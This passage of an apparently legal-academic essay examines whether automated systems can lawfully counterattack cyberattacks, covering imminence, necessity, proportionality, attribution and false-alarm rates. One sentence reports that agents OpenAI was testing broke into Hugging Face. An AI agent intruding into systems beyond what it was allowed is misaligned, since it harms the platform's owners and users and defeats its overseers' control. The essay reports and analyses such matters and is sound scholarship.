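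Other governments did not agree on a test for imminence. The G7, a group of large Western economies and Japan, affirmed Israel's right to defend itself without saying what made an attack imminent. French President Emmanuel Macron shared the aim of the American strikes but said they had no legal basis. In July, BRICS, whose members include China, Russia, India and Brazil, condemned the strikes on Iran as a violation of international law.

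On 28 February 2026, Israel and the United States attacked Iran again, on a much larger scale, while talks between Washington and Tehran were continuing. The United States Mission to the United Nations' *Letter dated 10 March 2026 from the Permanent Representative* (2026) said that any analysis of imminence had to account for Iran's "decades of consistently malign foreign and domestic conduct", going back to the seizure of the American embassy in 1979. It also cited Iran's growing missile production and said that the United States had exhausted peaceful measures.

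Just Security objects that any right of self-defence the embassy seizure created expired long ago. It also quotes the head of the US National Counterterrorism Center, who wrote in a March resignation letter that Iran "posed no imminent threat to our nation". The objection seems right. A long record of hostility may make an attack more likely, but if it also made an attack imminent, one would have been imminent for 47 years.

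The Security Council met on the day of the attack. According to the United Nations' *Iran Strikes Could Trigger Wider Conflict in Middle East, Secretary-General Warns*, the American delegate spoke of "a grave and mounting danger", which is closer to prevention than to imminence. Iran answered that it had been negotiating, and that the attack met none of the criteria for self-defence. China, Russia and Pakistan criticised the attack, and Colombia warned against "selective interpretations" of self-defence. Several European states criticised Iran's nuclear programme or its conduct, and Bahrain, speaking for the Gulf states, condemned the missiles that Iran had fired at them in response. No third state in the UN's summary endorsed the American and Israeli legal claim.

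By April the US government had stopped relying on imminence. In *Operation Epic Fury and International Law* (2026), the State Department's legal adviser, Reed Rubinstein, described the campaign as the latest round of an ongoing armed conflict. Lewis and Zengerle report that he considered it unnecessary to assess whether an Iranian attack was imminent.

If a long-running conflict removes the need for imminence, as this argument holds, a government could declare itself in conflict with a rival and program its automated response system to skip the imminence test. Just Security had already criticised the argument when it appeared in the March letter. An existing armed conflict means that humanitarian law applies, but it does not make a new resort to force lawful. Russia had been in an armed conflict with Ukraine since 2014, and its 2022 invasion was still illegal.

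### The facts behind each test

Network sensors record only what happens on the network, but the tests of imminence also depend on facts from outside it.

| Fact | Where it matters | What a network sensor can observe |
|---|---|---|
| Timing of the attack | Decisive for closeness in time; one item on the list of factors | A trigger command or a countdown in the code, but nothing if the attacker has not chosen a time |
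| Capability | All four tests | The intruder's access and what the malware can do, but not how many people a blackout would harm |
| Intent | All four tests, though prevention accepts weak evidence | Hints from the malware's functions and location |
| Commitment to attack | Decisive for the last-window test | Usually nothing before the trigger command |
| Later chances to defend | Decisive for the last-window test; one item on the list of factors | Whether technical defences still work, but not whether diplomacy or outside help might |
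| Pattern of earlier attacks | One item on the list of factors | Earlier intrusions on the same network, without proof of who ordered them |

Capability is the easiest of these to measure. Prevention, the most permissive test, relies mainly on capability, so it is also the easiest test to automate. An engineer who wanted a rule that software could apply reliably might choose something close to prevention without meaning to take a legal position.

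Intent is hard to judge because the same code can serve several purposes. Malware that can open circuit breakers is plainly not there to steal documents, but its owner may want it for a surprise attack, for retaliation if war comes, or as a threat to bargain with.

Deeks, Lubell and Murray (2018), in *Machine Learning, Artificial Intelligence, and the Use of Force by States*, make a similar distinction. They expect algorithms to detect live cyberattacks fairly easily, because the traffic matches a known pattern or looks unusual. Predicting whether a state will launch a conventional attack is much harder. States sometimes threaten force with no plan to use it, as Iraq may have done when it moved troops towards Kuwait's border in the 1990s. To predict an attack, an algorithm would have to account for domestic politics, economic interests and human psychology as well as troops and weapons.

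A government could give its system satellite images, intercepted messages and intelligence reports as well as network data, which would help it assess intent and commitment. However, much of this extra material would consist of human judgements, such as an analyst's conclusion that state B has decided to attack. The system would then be acting on a finding of imminence that a person had largely made, possibly days earlier.

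### The grid case and Volt Typhoon

On day 0 of the grid case, state A's system finds dormant malware that could open circuit breakers. The attack has no known starting time, so it is not close in time. It also fails the last-window test, since nothing shows that anyone has decided to attack, and state A can still delete the malware. The list of factors gives a less certain answer. The harm could be great, but nobody knows how probable or how near the attack is, and state A has other ways to defend itself. Only prevention would clearly favour force, since the capability is already in place.

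Finding the malware could shorten the time available. If state B learns of the discovery, it may use its access before losing it. A sensor might record a new connection to the malware, but the connection could as easily be a routine check as preparation for an attack.

On day 30 the command arrives, and the breakers will open in 90 seconds. The attack is now close in time and has arguably begun. Somebody has also committed to it, although the command alone is not enough to tell whether that was state B. The last-window test is met only if state A would otherwise lose its chance of effective defence, which it would not if isolating the substations would work. Under any of the tests, the expected blackout must also be grave enough to count as an armed attack. If those conditions are met, the attack would be imminent under all four tests.

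The choice of test therefore matters most between those dates. Suppose that on day 12 state B masses troops on the border, recalls its ambassador and threatens to cut off state A's electricity. A supporter of the last-window test could now argue that state B has committed itself, especially if state A doubts that it has found all the malware. A supporter of the time test would still want to know when the attack was coming. Yet the network sensors record nothing new, because the malware has not changed since day 0 and everything that might have made the attack imminent happened outside the network.

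Day 0 has a real counterpart in the intrusions by Volt Typhoon, Microsoft's name for a hacking group that American agencies attribute to the Chinese state. In February 2024 CISA, the NSA and the FBI reported that the group had entered the networks of communications, energy, transport and water operators in the United States and its territories, in some cases keeping its access for at least five years. Many of the targets had little value for spying, and the agencies concluded that the group was preparing to disrupt infrastructure in a future crisis or war. China denies involvement.

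The intruders mostly logged in with stolen passwords and used administrative tools already on the machines, so there was often no malware for a sensor to find. The agencies inferred the purpose from the choice of targets and from what they knew about China. The purpose was also conditional, since a state that prepares to cause blackouts if war breaks out has not decided to cause them. The Wall Street Journal reported in April 2025 that Chinese officials had indirectly linked the intrusions to American support for Taiwan, and that the Americans present had taken this as a warning. If so, the access was partly a means of deterrence, which is hard to distinguish from preparation for an attack.

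The known American response was defensive. The FBI obtained court permission to remove malware from hundreds of routers in the United States that the group had used as relays, and the agencies told operators how to find and evict intruders. The United States has not publicly claimed that Volt Typhoon gave it a right to use force. This may reflect caution towards a nuclear power more than a view of the law. Still, a government that favours a flexible idea of imminence treated years of planted access as something to remove, which is some evidence against programming a counterattack for day 0.

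Grimal and Sundaram (2017), discussing the difficulty of detecting dormant malware in *Cyber Warfare and Autonomous Self-Defence*, ask whether a victim might lawfully respond months after an attack if it learns only then who was responsible. Roscini allows some delay for attribution while an attack continues, but warns that a late response to a finished attack may be a reprisal, which the law forbids. Neither point helps a state that has found malware nobody has used, since no attack has occurred.

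### Whether better prediction should allow earlier force

If software could forecast attacks reliably, the lack of evidence on day 0 might matter less. In 2022 Grimal and Pollard, in *Embodied Artificial Intelligence and Jus ad Bellum Necessity*, proposed that the law should let advanced AI systems authorise force against grave threats that are not yet imminent. They call the proposal "undeniably controversial". The argument has four premises:

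1. Current law can make a state wait until defence is useless. Once nuclear missiles are in the air, a strike on the attacker may be little more than revenge.
2. AI will predict the conduct of states further ahead and more accurately than people can. In 2021 an American general described using AI to look days ahead, and later systems should see further.
3. A system that has calculated every move and countermove can establish in advance that force will be the last resort. It could work out in 2021 that nothing else would stop an attack in 2029, and act in 2021.
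4. Acting early may do less harm, and the system can include the aftermath of the fighting in its calculation.

The proposed safeguards would require the system to verify a credible threat that breached the UN Charter, then establish that force was the last resort, and finally check that the target was military and that civilian harm would not be excessive. The system would also have to assess whether the other country could rebuild afterwards.

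In Grimal and Pollard's worked example, an island state, Europa, faces a distant nuclear rival, Hegemone. Hegemone probes Europa's networks, gathers troops on a neighbouring island and calls it all a training exercise. Grimal and Pollard accept that Europa probably could not lawfully use force today. Under their proposal it could, if its AI calculated that an attack on something vital to Europa was otherwise inevitable. They mostly have in mind propaganda that provokes others into using force against Hegemone. They only briefly ask whether the system should also authorise direct force, such as a damaging cyber counterattack.

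The first premise is true of some attacks, especially nuclear ones. It is much less true of the grid case, where state A can defend itself after the command arrives. The fourth premise is plausible if the forecast is right, but a strike on a state that was never going to attack does only harm. Most of the argument therefore depends on prediction.

Roscini replies that the proposal mistakes statistical probability for certainty. Grimal and Pollard compare their system to a chess engine, but international politics, unlike chess, is not limited to two players and a fixed set of legal moves. Grimal and Pollard concede the contrast and accept that doubts about perfect prediction are "utterly defensible" with the technology of their day. They expect people to come to trust such systems once the forecasts prove reliable, even without knowing how the systems reach them. Roscini argues that stating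 that an attack is 90 percent likely would not be enough, and that the system would at least have to give the grounds for its estimate.

His other reply would hold even if the forecast were certain. A state that learns in 2021 of an attack due in 2029 has eight years to negotiate, seek allies, repair its defences or go to the Security Council. The earlier the warning, the harder it is to show that only force would work. Grimal and Pollard answer that the system will already have examined those alternatives and found that they fail. But that requires a second forecast, of how the other state would react to measures nobody has tried. Deeks and colleagues point out that machine learning finds correlations rather than causes, and a correlation between troop movements and war does not show whether a particular offer would have prevented the war.

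Roscini's second reply seems decisive for most cases. Better prediction is a reason to start peaceful measures sooner, and it supports early force only where the chance to defend will disappear long before the attack. The last-window test already covers that situation, and the state would still need evidence that the attacker had committed to attacking.

The American letter of March 2026 shows how the argument could work without AI. It cited a long record of hostile conduct, predicted that the hostility would continue, and used that prediction to justify force. A model's similar prediction, with a percentage attached, might look more objective even if the model had learned from the same record.

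### Too few armed attacks to learn from

Software learns to recognise cyberattacks from very large numbers of examples. Deeks and colleagues note that states have recognised relatively few events since 1945 as armed attacks, and that these differ so much that comparing them may be pointless. They suggest that states may need to postpone algorithms that predict such attacks until they have enough data. Some American courts use software to estimate how likely a defendant is to reoffend, but its designers had more data because they could study thousands of defendants.

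That concern partly reflects the methods of 2018, when predictive systems usually needed many labelled examples of what they predicted. A current language model can read diplomatic cables and troop reports and reason about them somewhat as an analyst would, without training on a labelled dataset of past wars. The shortage of past cases still makes such a model hard to test.

Suppose a government tested its model on 100 suitable past crises and the model judged every one correctly. A model with a 3 percent error rate would have about a 5 percent chance of a perfect score, since 0.97^100 is roughly 0.05. The test therefore could not confidently rule out an error rate of nearly 3 percent. Ruling out an error rate above 1 percent with the same confidence would take about 300 crises, all judged correctly. The model's training data probably also included histories of those crises, so its answers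 may reproduce known outcomes rather than predict them.

The choice of training cases reflects the government's own view of the law. Deeks and colleagues expect a state that is reluctant to use force to train its system on different historical examples from a state that reads the Charter permissively. A label such as "imminent" would record how each state's lawyers judged Osiraq or Iran, and the system would learn to reproduce those judgments.

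New cases may not solve the problem either. When a state strikes first, nobody finds out whether the predicted attack would have happened. Israel and the United States cannot observe what Iran would have done if they had held back in June 2025. A system that acted on its own forecasts would keep preventing the observations needed to check them, and its false alarms could be mistaken for successes.

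## Necessity and the alternatives to force

A state under armed attack may use force only if no milder measure would protect it. This may be the hardest condition for an automated counterattack to meet, because the victim can often stop a cyber operation on its own network without touching the attacker's machines.

### What necessity asks

For Roscini, necessity depends only on whether the victim has any reasonably available alternative to armed force, such as negotiation, economic sanctions, police action or cyber defences short of force. Roberto Ago, who reported on state responsibility to the UN's International Law Commission, explained in 1980 that a state that could have achieved the same result without force has no justification for breaking the general ban on it.

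An armed attack gives the victim state a right to defend itself, and necessity separately limits how it may do so. Suppose the blackout in the grid case would be deadly enough to count as an armed attack, and the command to open the breakers has arrived. State A now has a right of self-defence, but if it can delete the malware in time, force is unnecessary and a forcible counterattack would be unlawful.

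Imminence does not establish that force is necessary either, whichever test of imminence a state uses. Roscini treats it as evidence of necessity, since a victim usually has fewer alternatives left as an attack gets closer. For attacks already under way, he quotes the lawyers Dapo Akande and Thomas Liefländer, who see an "almost irrebuttable presumption" that peaceful means are inadequate. That presumption makes sense for tanks crossing a border but fits cyberattacks badly, because a defender can often delete malware while it is running. A programmer would therefore be wrong to treat "attack under way" as proof of necessity.

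The victim state does not have to try every alternative before using force. Roscini, citing Green, argues that a state may skip an option it could reasonably expect to fail. With 90 seconds left, state A need not ask state B in writing to stop. But skipping an option requires a forecast, and other states may later ask what it was based on. The International Court of Justice held in *Oil Platforms* (2003), a case between Iran and the United States, that the test of necessity is strict and objective and leaves the defending state no discretion. If state A cited its model's prediction that blocking would fail, that would be a poor answer unless it could show the basis for the prediction.

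*Exploring the Necessity and Proportionality of Self-Defense in the Cyber Context* (O'Meara, 2025) applies these rules to cyber operations. If passive defence would "reliably and completely" stop the attack, the victim may not use force, whether cyber or conventional. A defence that works half the time does not meet that standard, so it does not rule out force. Patching the vulnerability that let the attacker in may also be enough to make force unnecessary. A state may also block what it can and use force against the rest.

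Necessity also restricts the choice of target. O'Meara writes that defensive force must be directed at the source of the attack, and only at military targets connected with it. A self-replicating worm would normally fail this test because its user cannot confine it to the attacker's machines. The defender must also know who the attacker is, which O'Meara considers a problem for any automated defence that goes beyond passive measures.

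Some counterattacks fall between passive defence and force. If state A switched off the server in state C for ten minutes without damaging it, many lawyers would not call that force. O'Meara counts such measures among the alternatives that can make force unnecessary, but warns that the more aggressive ones may themselves amount to force. State A would still need a legal basis for interfering with a computer in another country.

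On the usual view, self-defence justifies only force, so state A would have to justify a non-forcible response under the rules on countermeasures or the plea of necessity. Buchan, in *Non-Forcible Measures and the Law of Self-Defence*, argues instead that self-defence can justify any measure needed to repel an armed attack, forcible or not. His view would remove an oddity in the usual one, which lets a state under attack bomb a server but requires a different justification for switching it off. The measure must still be needed, however, and state A would struggle to explain why it entered a foreign computer when it could have deleted a file on its own computer.

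### Necessity after the first response

Force must remain necessary for as long as it continues. In the *Nicaragua* case, the ICJ found that the United States had begun its measures months after El Salvador's government had repulsed the main rebel offensive, so they were no longer necessary. An automated response system would have to reassess necessity after every action. If it attacked the server at second 15 and isolation succeeded at second 20, it would have to stop the attack.

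Diplomatic developments could end the need for force. Roscini writes that a victim should normally demand that the attacker stop before using force, unless the demand would be pointless. A system that decides alone would have to send the demand itself or wait long enough for an official to send it. UN Security Council measures can suspend the right of self-defence even if they are not military, but they must be effective. Roscini therefore wants a person to be able to interrupt the system if the Council acts.

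O'Meara thinks the Council is probably an unrealistic alternative to force, given how fast and unpredictable cyberattacks are. That is plainly right for the first 90 seconds, but an automated system might exchange attacks with an opponent for days, long enough for the attacker to offer a ceasefire or the Council to meet. Somebody would have to update the software if either happened.

### Proportionality and when a response must end

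Lawyers read proportionality in two ways. One, the quantitative reading, compares the size of the response with the size of the attack. *Oil Platforms* gives it some support. After a mine badly damaged an American warship without killing anyone, American forces destroyed two Iranian frigates and several other vessels and aircraft. The court found this disproportionate as a response to the mining.

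The purpose-based reading compares the response with what is needed to stop the attack. Most scholars, including Roscini, prefer it because a limit based on the attack's size could deny a state its only effective defence. Size is still evidence of purpose, since a response far larger than the attack looks like punishment.

Suppose an attack comes from 100 hijacked computers and opens ten breakers. A quantitative rule might cap the response at ten computers, leaving the other 90 to continue the attack. A purpose-based rule might permit a response against all 100 or, if one server controls them, against only that server. Roscini acknowledges that the quantitative rule would be easier to program. As with imminence, however, most lawyers do not accept the version that is easier to program.

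All harm counts, including harm to civilians and to states that have no part in the dispute. O'Meara explains that this harm is hard to estimate in cyberspace because military and civilian traffic share cables, satellites and routers, and the sender may be unable to predict which route a cyber operation will take. If nobody can put bounds on the harm, compliance may be impossible, in which case the law prohibits the tool. O'Meara also advises defenders to limit their first cyber responses until they understand the full threat. That advice is hard to reconcile with automatic counterattack, which appeals to governments mainly because it acts before anyone understands the full threat.

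A counterattack could hit exactly the right server and still do more than the defence required. *Autonomous weapon systems and jus ad bellum* (Blanchard and Taddeo, 2022) distinguishes precision, which is a property of a weapon, from proportionality, which depends on what the weapon's user is trying to achieve and at what cost. The paper is about the ethics of war rather than the law, but the distinction applies here too.

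On the usual view, the response must end once the victim has neutralised the attack. Yoram Dinstein disagrees where self-defence has become a full war, which he thinks a state may continue until the enemy's total defeat. According to Ago, a state that has suffered a series of attacks may also take one larger action to end them. Neither view would help state A after a single attempt to open its breakers. Keeping the server offline for a week after deleting the malware would be punitive. A programmer could avoid this by making the shutdown end when the malware is removed. If the system destroys the server, it cannot undo the damage when the need for it ends.

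### Whether reasonableness and excess can be coded

Roscini contrasts self-defence with a speed limit. A camera can enforce a speed limit because the limit is a number and the camera measures speed. The law of self-defence has no numerical threshold for when an alternative is "reasonably" available or when harm is "excessive". Both judgements depend on the circumstances, and deciding whether harm is excessive also requires weighing unlike things, such as one state's safety against damage to another's economy.

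Citing a 2019 Red Cross report, he adds that AI systems cannot understand the meaning of concepts or reason abstractly. This claim is less convincing now that a language model can discuss at length whether blocking was a reasonable alternative, and give reasons. But its conclusion is difficult to check, because states still disagree about the hard cases, so there is no agreed set of answers to test the model against.

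Roscini is more hopeful about AI that informs a decision. It could run war games that reveal peaceful options officials had missed, estimate whether an attack that has stopped is likely to resume, and forecast the damage from a response, including environmental damage. He infers that better tools could raise the standard a state has to meet, because a state must judge necessity on the information reasonably available to it. For example, a government whose software can test many ways of blocking an attack would have less excuse for overlooking one that works.

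A system that decided alone, like Haataja's hypothetical Chaos, would have to make these judgements itself. Before using force against state B, Chaos would have to estimate the attack's effects on computers and in the physical world, and rule out peaceful options such as settling the dispute. Haataja's main scenario assumes that blocking has failed, so the question an engineer would probably find easiest, whether blocking would work, is already answered and only the diplomatic ones remain. Haataja accepts that the counterattack could in principle be lawful if state A had authorised Chaos to make these judgements and Chaos made them correctly, but he doubts that any system could get them right.

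In a second scenario, Chaos finds state B's malware before anyone has used it. Haataja considers necessity "particularly problematic" here, because Chaos could delete the malware.

Grimal and Sundaram test automated self-defence at three points between an attack's launch and its impact. At the earliest point there is no attack, so force is neither necessary nor proportionate. When an attack is only threatened, the system may block it, but force would be lawful only if the law allows anticipatory self-defence and the system can identify the attacker. Just before impact, force could in theory be both necessary and proportionate, again if the system can identify the attacker. Grimal and Sundaram still conclude that an automated response could at best be "of a blocking nature". This limit is stricter than their third case requires, and seems to reflect their doubts about attribution more than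 the concept of necessity.

### Necessity as five conditions

The test can still be written down in a form that software could follow, if only to find out where it breaks. An automated response system would counterattack only if all five of these conditions held, and would stop at the first that failed:

1. The attack is confirmed, and is grave enough to permit self-defence.
2. Passive defence is insufficient, and so is every other peaceful measure.
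3. The attack will be complete before a person can decide.
4. The counterattack would stop it.
5. The effects of the counterattack would stay contained.

The third condition is included because it gives the reason for leaving the decision to software. It is not part of the law of necessity, which concerns whether force is needed rather than who decides to use it. If a competent person can decide in time, the state may still need force, but it does not need an automatic counterattack.

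| Condition | What the system can measure | What it can only estimate | What depends on political facts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attack confirmed | Whether a command has arrived and what the malware will do with it | How long the blackout would last and how many people it would harm | Where the state sets the threshold for an armed attack |
| Passive defence insufficient | Whether deletion succeeded and whether the breakers still respond | Whether hidden copies remain, and what harm isolation would cause | Whether the attacker would obey a demand to stop, whether state C would help, and whether the Security Council has acted |
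| No time for a person | The countdown, and how quickly operators respond in drills | The time left if the code contains no countdown | Who has the authority to approve a counterattack |
| Counterattack would stop it | Whether the malware is still exchanging messages with the server | Whether the attacker has a second server | Whether the attacker would give up or try something else |
| Effects contained | How the tool behaved in tests | What else runs on the server and who relies on it | How state C and its allies would respond |

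Officials could enter some of the political facts as settings. On day 12 someone might record that state B had rejected a demand to stop. By day 30 state B might have a new government, and the setting would be wrong.

Even without political facts, uncertainty compounds across the conditions. Suppose the system is 90 percent confident of each condition and errors in each are independent. The chance that all five hold is 0.9^5, or about 59 percent. To be 90 percent confident of the whole test, the system would need about 98 percent confidence in each condition. In practice the errors would often be linked, since one misunderstanding of the malware could make the system wrong about the first, second and fourth conditions together. The law sets no threshold for how confident the system must be.

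### The conditions on day 30

On day 30 of the grid case, the malware receives its command and will open the breakers in 90 seconds. Suppose it sits on 20 computers, each of which controls one substation. One plausible sequence, with invented times, is:

- Second 0: the command arrives from the server in state C.
- Second 2: the system matches the command to the breaker-opening function it found on day 0. The technical half of the first condition holds.
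- Second 3: the system starts deleting the malware. By second 10 it has cleaned 17 of the 20 computers.
- Second 11: it cuts the other three computers off from the network that carries their orders to the breakers.
- Second 15: it tests the connection and finds that the three infected computers can no longer reach any breaker.

The second condition is no longer met, because passive defence was sufficient. The system does not counterattack, and 75 seconds remain. Engineers drive to three substations and run them by hand until someone has cleaned the computers.

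Suppose that one substation stays connected, and 8,000 homes will lose power for an hour. Passive defence was not quite sufficient, but the remaining harm is a nuisance and, on the majority view, would probably not amount to an armed attack. A lawyer might judge the attack by what the attacker intended for all 20 substations, but state A would still find it hard to justify using force abroad to spare one district an hour without power.

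If deletion and isolation fail everywhere in midwinter, the first two conditions may both hold, but the third is in doubt. An operator who received the alert at second 2 has had 13 seconds to read it and has 75 left, which is probably enough to approve or reject a prepared response. If state A's law lets only a minister approve, nobody can decide in time, but that is because of state A's own rules. A government could satisfy the third condition by giving nobody on shift any authority, so other states have reason to view it with suspicion.

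The fourth condition is harder still. The command has already arrived, so shutting down the server will change nothing if the malware can finish alone. If the malware needs the server, state A can usually get the same result by blocking the connection at its own end. A counterattack therefore adds something only in a narrow range of cases, mainly when the attacker can keep finding new routes into the network.

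The speed of attacks is a stronger reason to automate isolation than to automate counterattack, although it is usually cited for the latter. An attack that moves too fast for a person to approve a counterattack also moves too fast for a person to order isolation. Isolation has no effects in another state, does not require the defender to know who is attacking, and is usually reversible. As long as isolation would work, necessity forbids force. If a state automated counterattack but left isolation to human operators, its lack of alternatives to force would be partly its own choice.

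This argument assumes that isolation is cheap. For an office laptop it is. For an electricity grid it may not be.

### When isolation would black out hospitals

The case for automatic counterattack is strongest when passive defence causes the harm it was meant to prevent. Suppose that on day 30 the server in state C is running an AI agent that is opening breakers one by one. State A blocks the agent's connection, and the agent finds another within three seconds. Switzerland's cyber security centre has described agents that change methods in this way when a defence stops them.

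State A could shut the agent out by cutting every link to the substations. But this grid cannot keep its voltage stable without those links, so the substations would shut down and the region would lose power. The backup generators at two hospitals are out of service, and 30 patients there depend on ventilators. If state A does nothing, the agent will bring down the whole grid in 90 seconds, and repairs could take days. Disabling the server would probably stop the agent.

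Isolation is available here but hard to call reasonable, because it would itself cause much of the harm the attacker intended. It also fails O'Meara's description of an adequate passive defence, since it would not completely stop the attack's effects. The idea of last resort does not obviously require a state to let its own patients die before it may switch off a foreign server. A rule that always put passive defence first would therefore give the wrong answer in this case, and the second condition has to count the harm isolation would do.

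Once the program counts that harm, it has to compare it with the harm from a counterattack. Suppose each of the 30 patients has a 10 percent chance of dying if state A isolates the grid, which makes three expected deaths. Suppose also that a counterattack has a 70 percent chance of working, and that state A can still isolate the grid in time if it fails. If state A tries the counterattack first, the expected deaths are 0.3 × 3, or 0.9, which is 2.1 fewer than if it isolates the grid immediately.

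But that calculation counts only deaths in state A. The server may also support a hospital in state C. A 5 percent chance of killing 50 people there would mean 2.5 expected deaths, which is more than the expected number saved in state A. The answer depends on what else the server does, which state A's sensors cannot observe. Even with perfect figures, the law has no settled rule for weighing a patient in state A against one in state C. Roscini's doubt about weighing unlike things applies fully here.

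The case is harder because State C has attacked nobody. Roscini accepts that a state may use force in self-defence on a neutral state's territory, but only if that is necessary and proportionate for stopping the attack. The law would be less settled if the attackers were a private group with no state behind them. O'Meara reports that a limited number of states and scholars would allow force on the host state's territory if the host is "unwilling or unable" to stop the group, while France rejects that doctrine for cyber operations. State C might well have switched the server off if asked, but a system that acts within seconds leaves no time to find out.

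The hospital case still does not show that software should make the decision. An operator could choose between two prepared options in 90 seconds, and might know something the system does not, such as that one hospital had repaired its generator that morning. Leaving the operator out could be justified only if the deadline were shorter, perhaps ten seconds. State A would then have a serious claim that an automatic counterattack was necessary, provided its estimates were sound and the shutdown was brief.

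State A would also have to explain why it had not repaired the generators or moved the patients in the previous 30 days. Failing to take precautions does not clearly cancel a state's right to defend itself, but it makes it harder to argue that a counterattack was the only reasonable choice.

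## Attribution, false positives and mistaken self-defence

A state that uses force in self-defence must direct it at the source of an armed attack. Before striking back in the grid case, state A's system would therefore have to correctly determine whether the operation amounts to an armed attack and who is responsible. Investigators often need weeks to find out who carried out a cyber operation. Armed attacks are also so rare that most alarms from even a very accurate detector will be false. Lawyers disagree about whether a state is excused if its system strikes because of a reasonable mistake.

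### From the machine to the state

Attribution has three steps. Investigators look for the machine that sent the hostile commands, then for the people who controlled it, and then for the state, if any, that those people worked for.

Internet traffic carries a source address, which the sender can forge. Forgery works best for floods of junk traffic, where the attacker needs no answer. An intruder who wants to read files or give commands has to receive replies, so the address must belong to a real machine. Often the intruder has hijacked that machine, and it may be the last of several in different countries. Its logs, if it keeps any, show only the previous machine. To read them, the defender needs the owner's cooperation, a court order or an intrusion of its own. A system that traces an attack to the nearest address and strikes there is therefore likely to hit another victim.

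To identify the people behind an attacking machine, investigators compare the attackers' code, rented servers, working hours and language settings with those of earlier operations. The strongest evidence often comes from other sources, such as intercepted messages or an informant. Code is a poor clue by itself because other people can reuse it. In April 2017 a group calling itself the Shadow Brokers published EternalBlue, a hacking tool that the NSA had reportedly built. Within three months it appeared in two destructive worms: WannaCry, which the United States attributed to North Korea, and NotPetya, which it attributed to Russia. A program that matched code to its original owner would have wrongly attributed both attacks to the United States.

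The last step, attributing the operation to a state, is partly a legal question. A state is responsible for its own organs, such as a military unit, and for private people who act on its instructions or under its direction or control. In the *Nicaragua* case, the International Court of Justice required "effective control" of the particular operations. It found that the United States was not responsible for the rebels' abuses, even though it had armed and trained them. By that standard, a government could pay and equip a hacking group without being responsible for everything the group does. A UN group of government experts agreed in 2015 that an operation may not be attributable to a state just because it was launched from that state's territory or infrastructure.

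Some sophisticated cyberattacks have no state behind them. The AI evaluator METR reported that in July 2026, agents OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. No government was involved, so software designed to attribute every sophisticated attack to a state would have produced a false attribution. In other cases, investigators only suspect a state's involvement. Just Security, for example, describes an AI-assisted attack on Taiwan with suspected links to China.

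### How long attribution has taken

Governments have taken between a few weeks and a few years to name those responsible for well-known operations.

| Operation | Culprits named | Time taken |
|---|---|---|
| Solar Sunrise (Pentagon networks, February 1998) | Two Californian teenagers and an Israeli | About three weeks for the Californians, six for the Israeli |
| Sony Pictures (November 2014) | North Korea | 25 days |
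| WannaCry (May 2017) | North Korea | 7 months |
| NotPetya (June 2017) | Russia | Almost 8 months |
| Olympic Destroyer (Winter Olympics, February 2018) | Russia | 2 weeks for anonymous officials, 32 months for formal charges |
| Viasat (satellite network used in Ukraine, February 2022) | Russia | 11 weeks |

These figures overstate how long governments took to reach a private view, because governments also had to consult allies and protect their sources before going public. The two figures for Olympic Destroyer show how long that delay can be. The Sony attribution was quick partly because, according to the New York Times, the NSA had been inside North Korean networks for years.

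A state can probably attribute an attack within seconds only if it already has access to the attacker's networks. If state A were inside state B's military networks, its system might detect the order to trigger the malware as it was sent. But state A can do this only for the few rivals whose networks it has penetrated. If its system detected no order, state B might be innocent, or it might have used a network state A did not know about.

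### Solar Sunrise and Olympic Destroyer

In February 1998 intruders entered unclassified Pentagon networks through a known flaw in the Solaris operating system. The United States was moving forces to the Persian Gulf for possible strikes on Iraq, which was obstructing UN weapons inspectors. Some of the intrusions came through an internet provider in the United Arab Emirates, and some of the networks handled military logistics. Officials suspected Iraq of trying to disrupt the deployment. John Hamre, the deputy defence secretary, called it the most organised and systematic attack the Pentagon had yet seen. On 25 February the FBI searched the homes of two teenagers in Cloverdale, California, and in March Israeli police arrested their mentor, 18-year-old Ehud Tenenbaum.

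The teenagers had used the Emirati provider as a relay with no intention of framing Iraq, but the crisis made an ordinary relay look like a hostile act. An automatic trace would have led to a computer in the Gulf and seemed to confirm the suspicion of Iraq. A counterattack would have hit a company in a friendly country, and it would have had no lawful basis against anyone, since the intruders had destroyed nothing and injured nobody.

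The makers of the Olympic Destroyer malware tried to mislead investigators about its origin. It struck on 9 February 2018, during the opening ceremony of the Winter Olympics in Pyeongchang, South Korea. It took down the Games' website and Wi-Fi, and technicians worked through the night to restore them. Security companies soon found clues that pointed variously to North Korea, China and Russia.

The most persuasive clue was a hidden record that Microsoft's development tools leave inside a program, listing the tools that built it. Kaspersky, a Russian security company, found that the record exactly matched one in malware from Lazarus, a North Korean group. Its researchers then checked the record against the rest of the program and concluded that the listed tools could not have produced the code. Somebody had copied the record from the older malware. In October 2020 American prosecutors charged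 six Russian military intelligence officers over operations that included Olympic Destroyer.

Olympic Destroyer is more worrying than Solar Sunrise for an automated response system because the false evidence seemed to identify a specific attacker. A rule that relied on exact matches would have attributed the attack to North Korea with high confidence. In Solar Sunrise the evidence was thin, so a cautious system might have made no attribution. Software could certainly run Kaspersky's consistency check today, but a forger who expected the check could make the false record consistent.

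In the grid case, state A has less evidence than the investigators had in either of the other cases. Its trace ends at a server in state C, and the only evidence pointing to state B is that the malware resembles state B's tools.

### Why most alarms would be false

An automated system can also be wrong about whether an armed attack is happening. How often it is wrong depends on the detector's accuracy and on how rare armed attacks are. The following figures are illustrative.

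Suppose a national system examines 10 million serious alerts a year, and one of them is an armed attack. The system catches 99 percent of armed attacks and wrongly flags only 0.01 percent of everything else. It will then raise about 1,000 false alarms a year (9,999,999 × 0.0001), or nearly three a day. The chance that any given flag is true is:

0.99 / (0.99 + 1,000) ≈ 0.1 percent

A system that counterattacked every time it flagged an attack would be wrong about 999 times in 1,000, even if it judged 99.99 percent of harmless alerts correctly. For 90 percent of its flags to be right, it could raise only about one false alarm every nine years, which requires a false-positive rate of about 1 in 90 million. Detecting real attacks more reliably would barely help, because there is only one a year.

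Measured error rates are much higher than that. In 2018 Anderson and Roth published EMBER, a widely used benchmark for detecting Windows malware. Their baseline model caught more than 92 percent of malicious files with a false-positive rate just under 0.1 percent, which would mean roughly 10,000 false alarms a year in the example. Newer models should do better, but laboratory results may overstate their accuracy. In 2022 Arp and colleagues reviewed 30 papers on machine learning in security and found at least three methodological flaws in each.

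Data from working networks suggest that the illustrative base rate is plausible. Yang and colleagues' *True Attacks, Attack Attempts, or Benign Triggers?* (2024) analysed 115 million network alerts that one security centre received between 2018 and 2022. The centre knew of 11 successful attacks, or about one for every 10 million alerts. The comparison is rough because one attack can set off many alerts, but these were ordinary intrusions, and armed attacks are far rarer.

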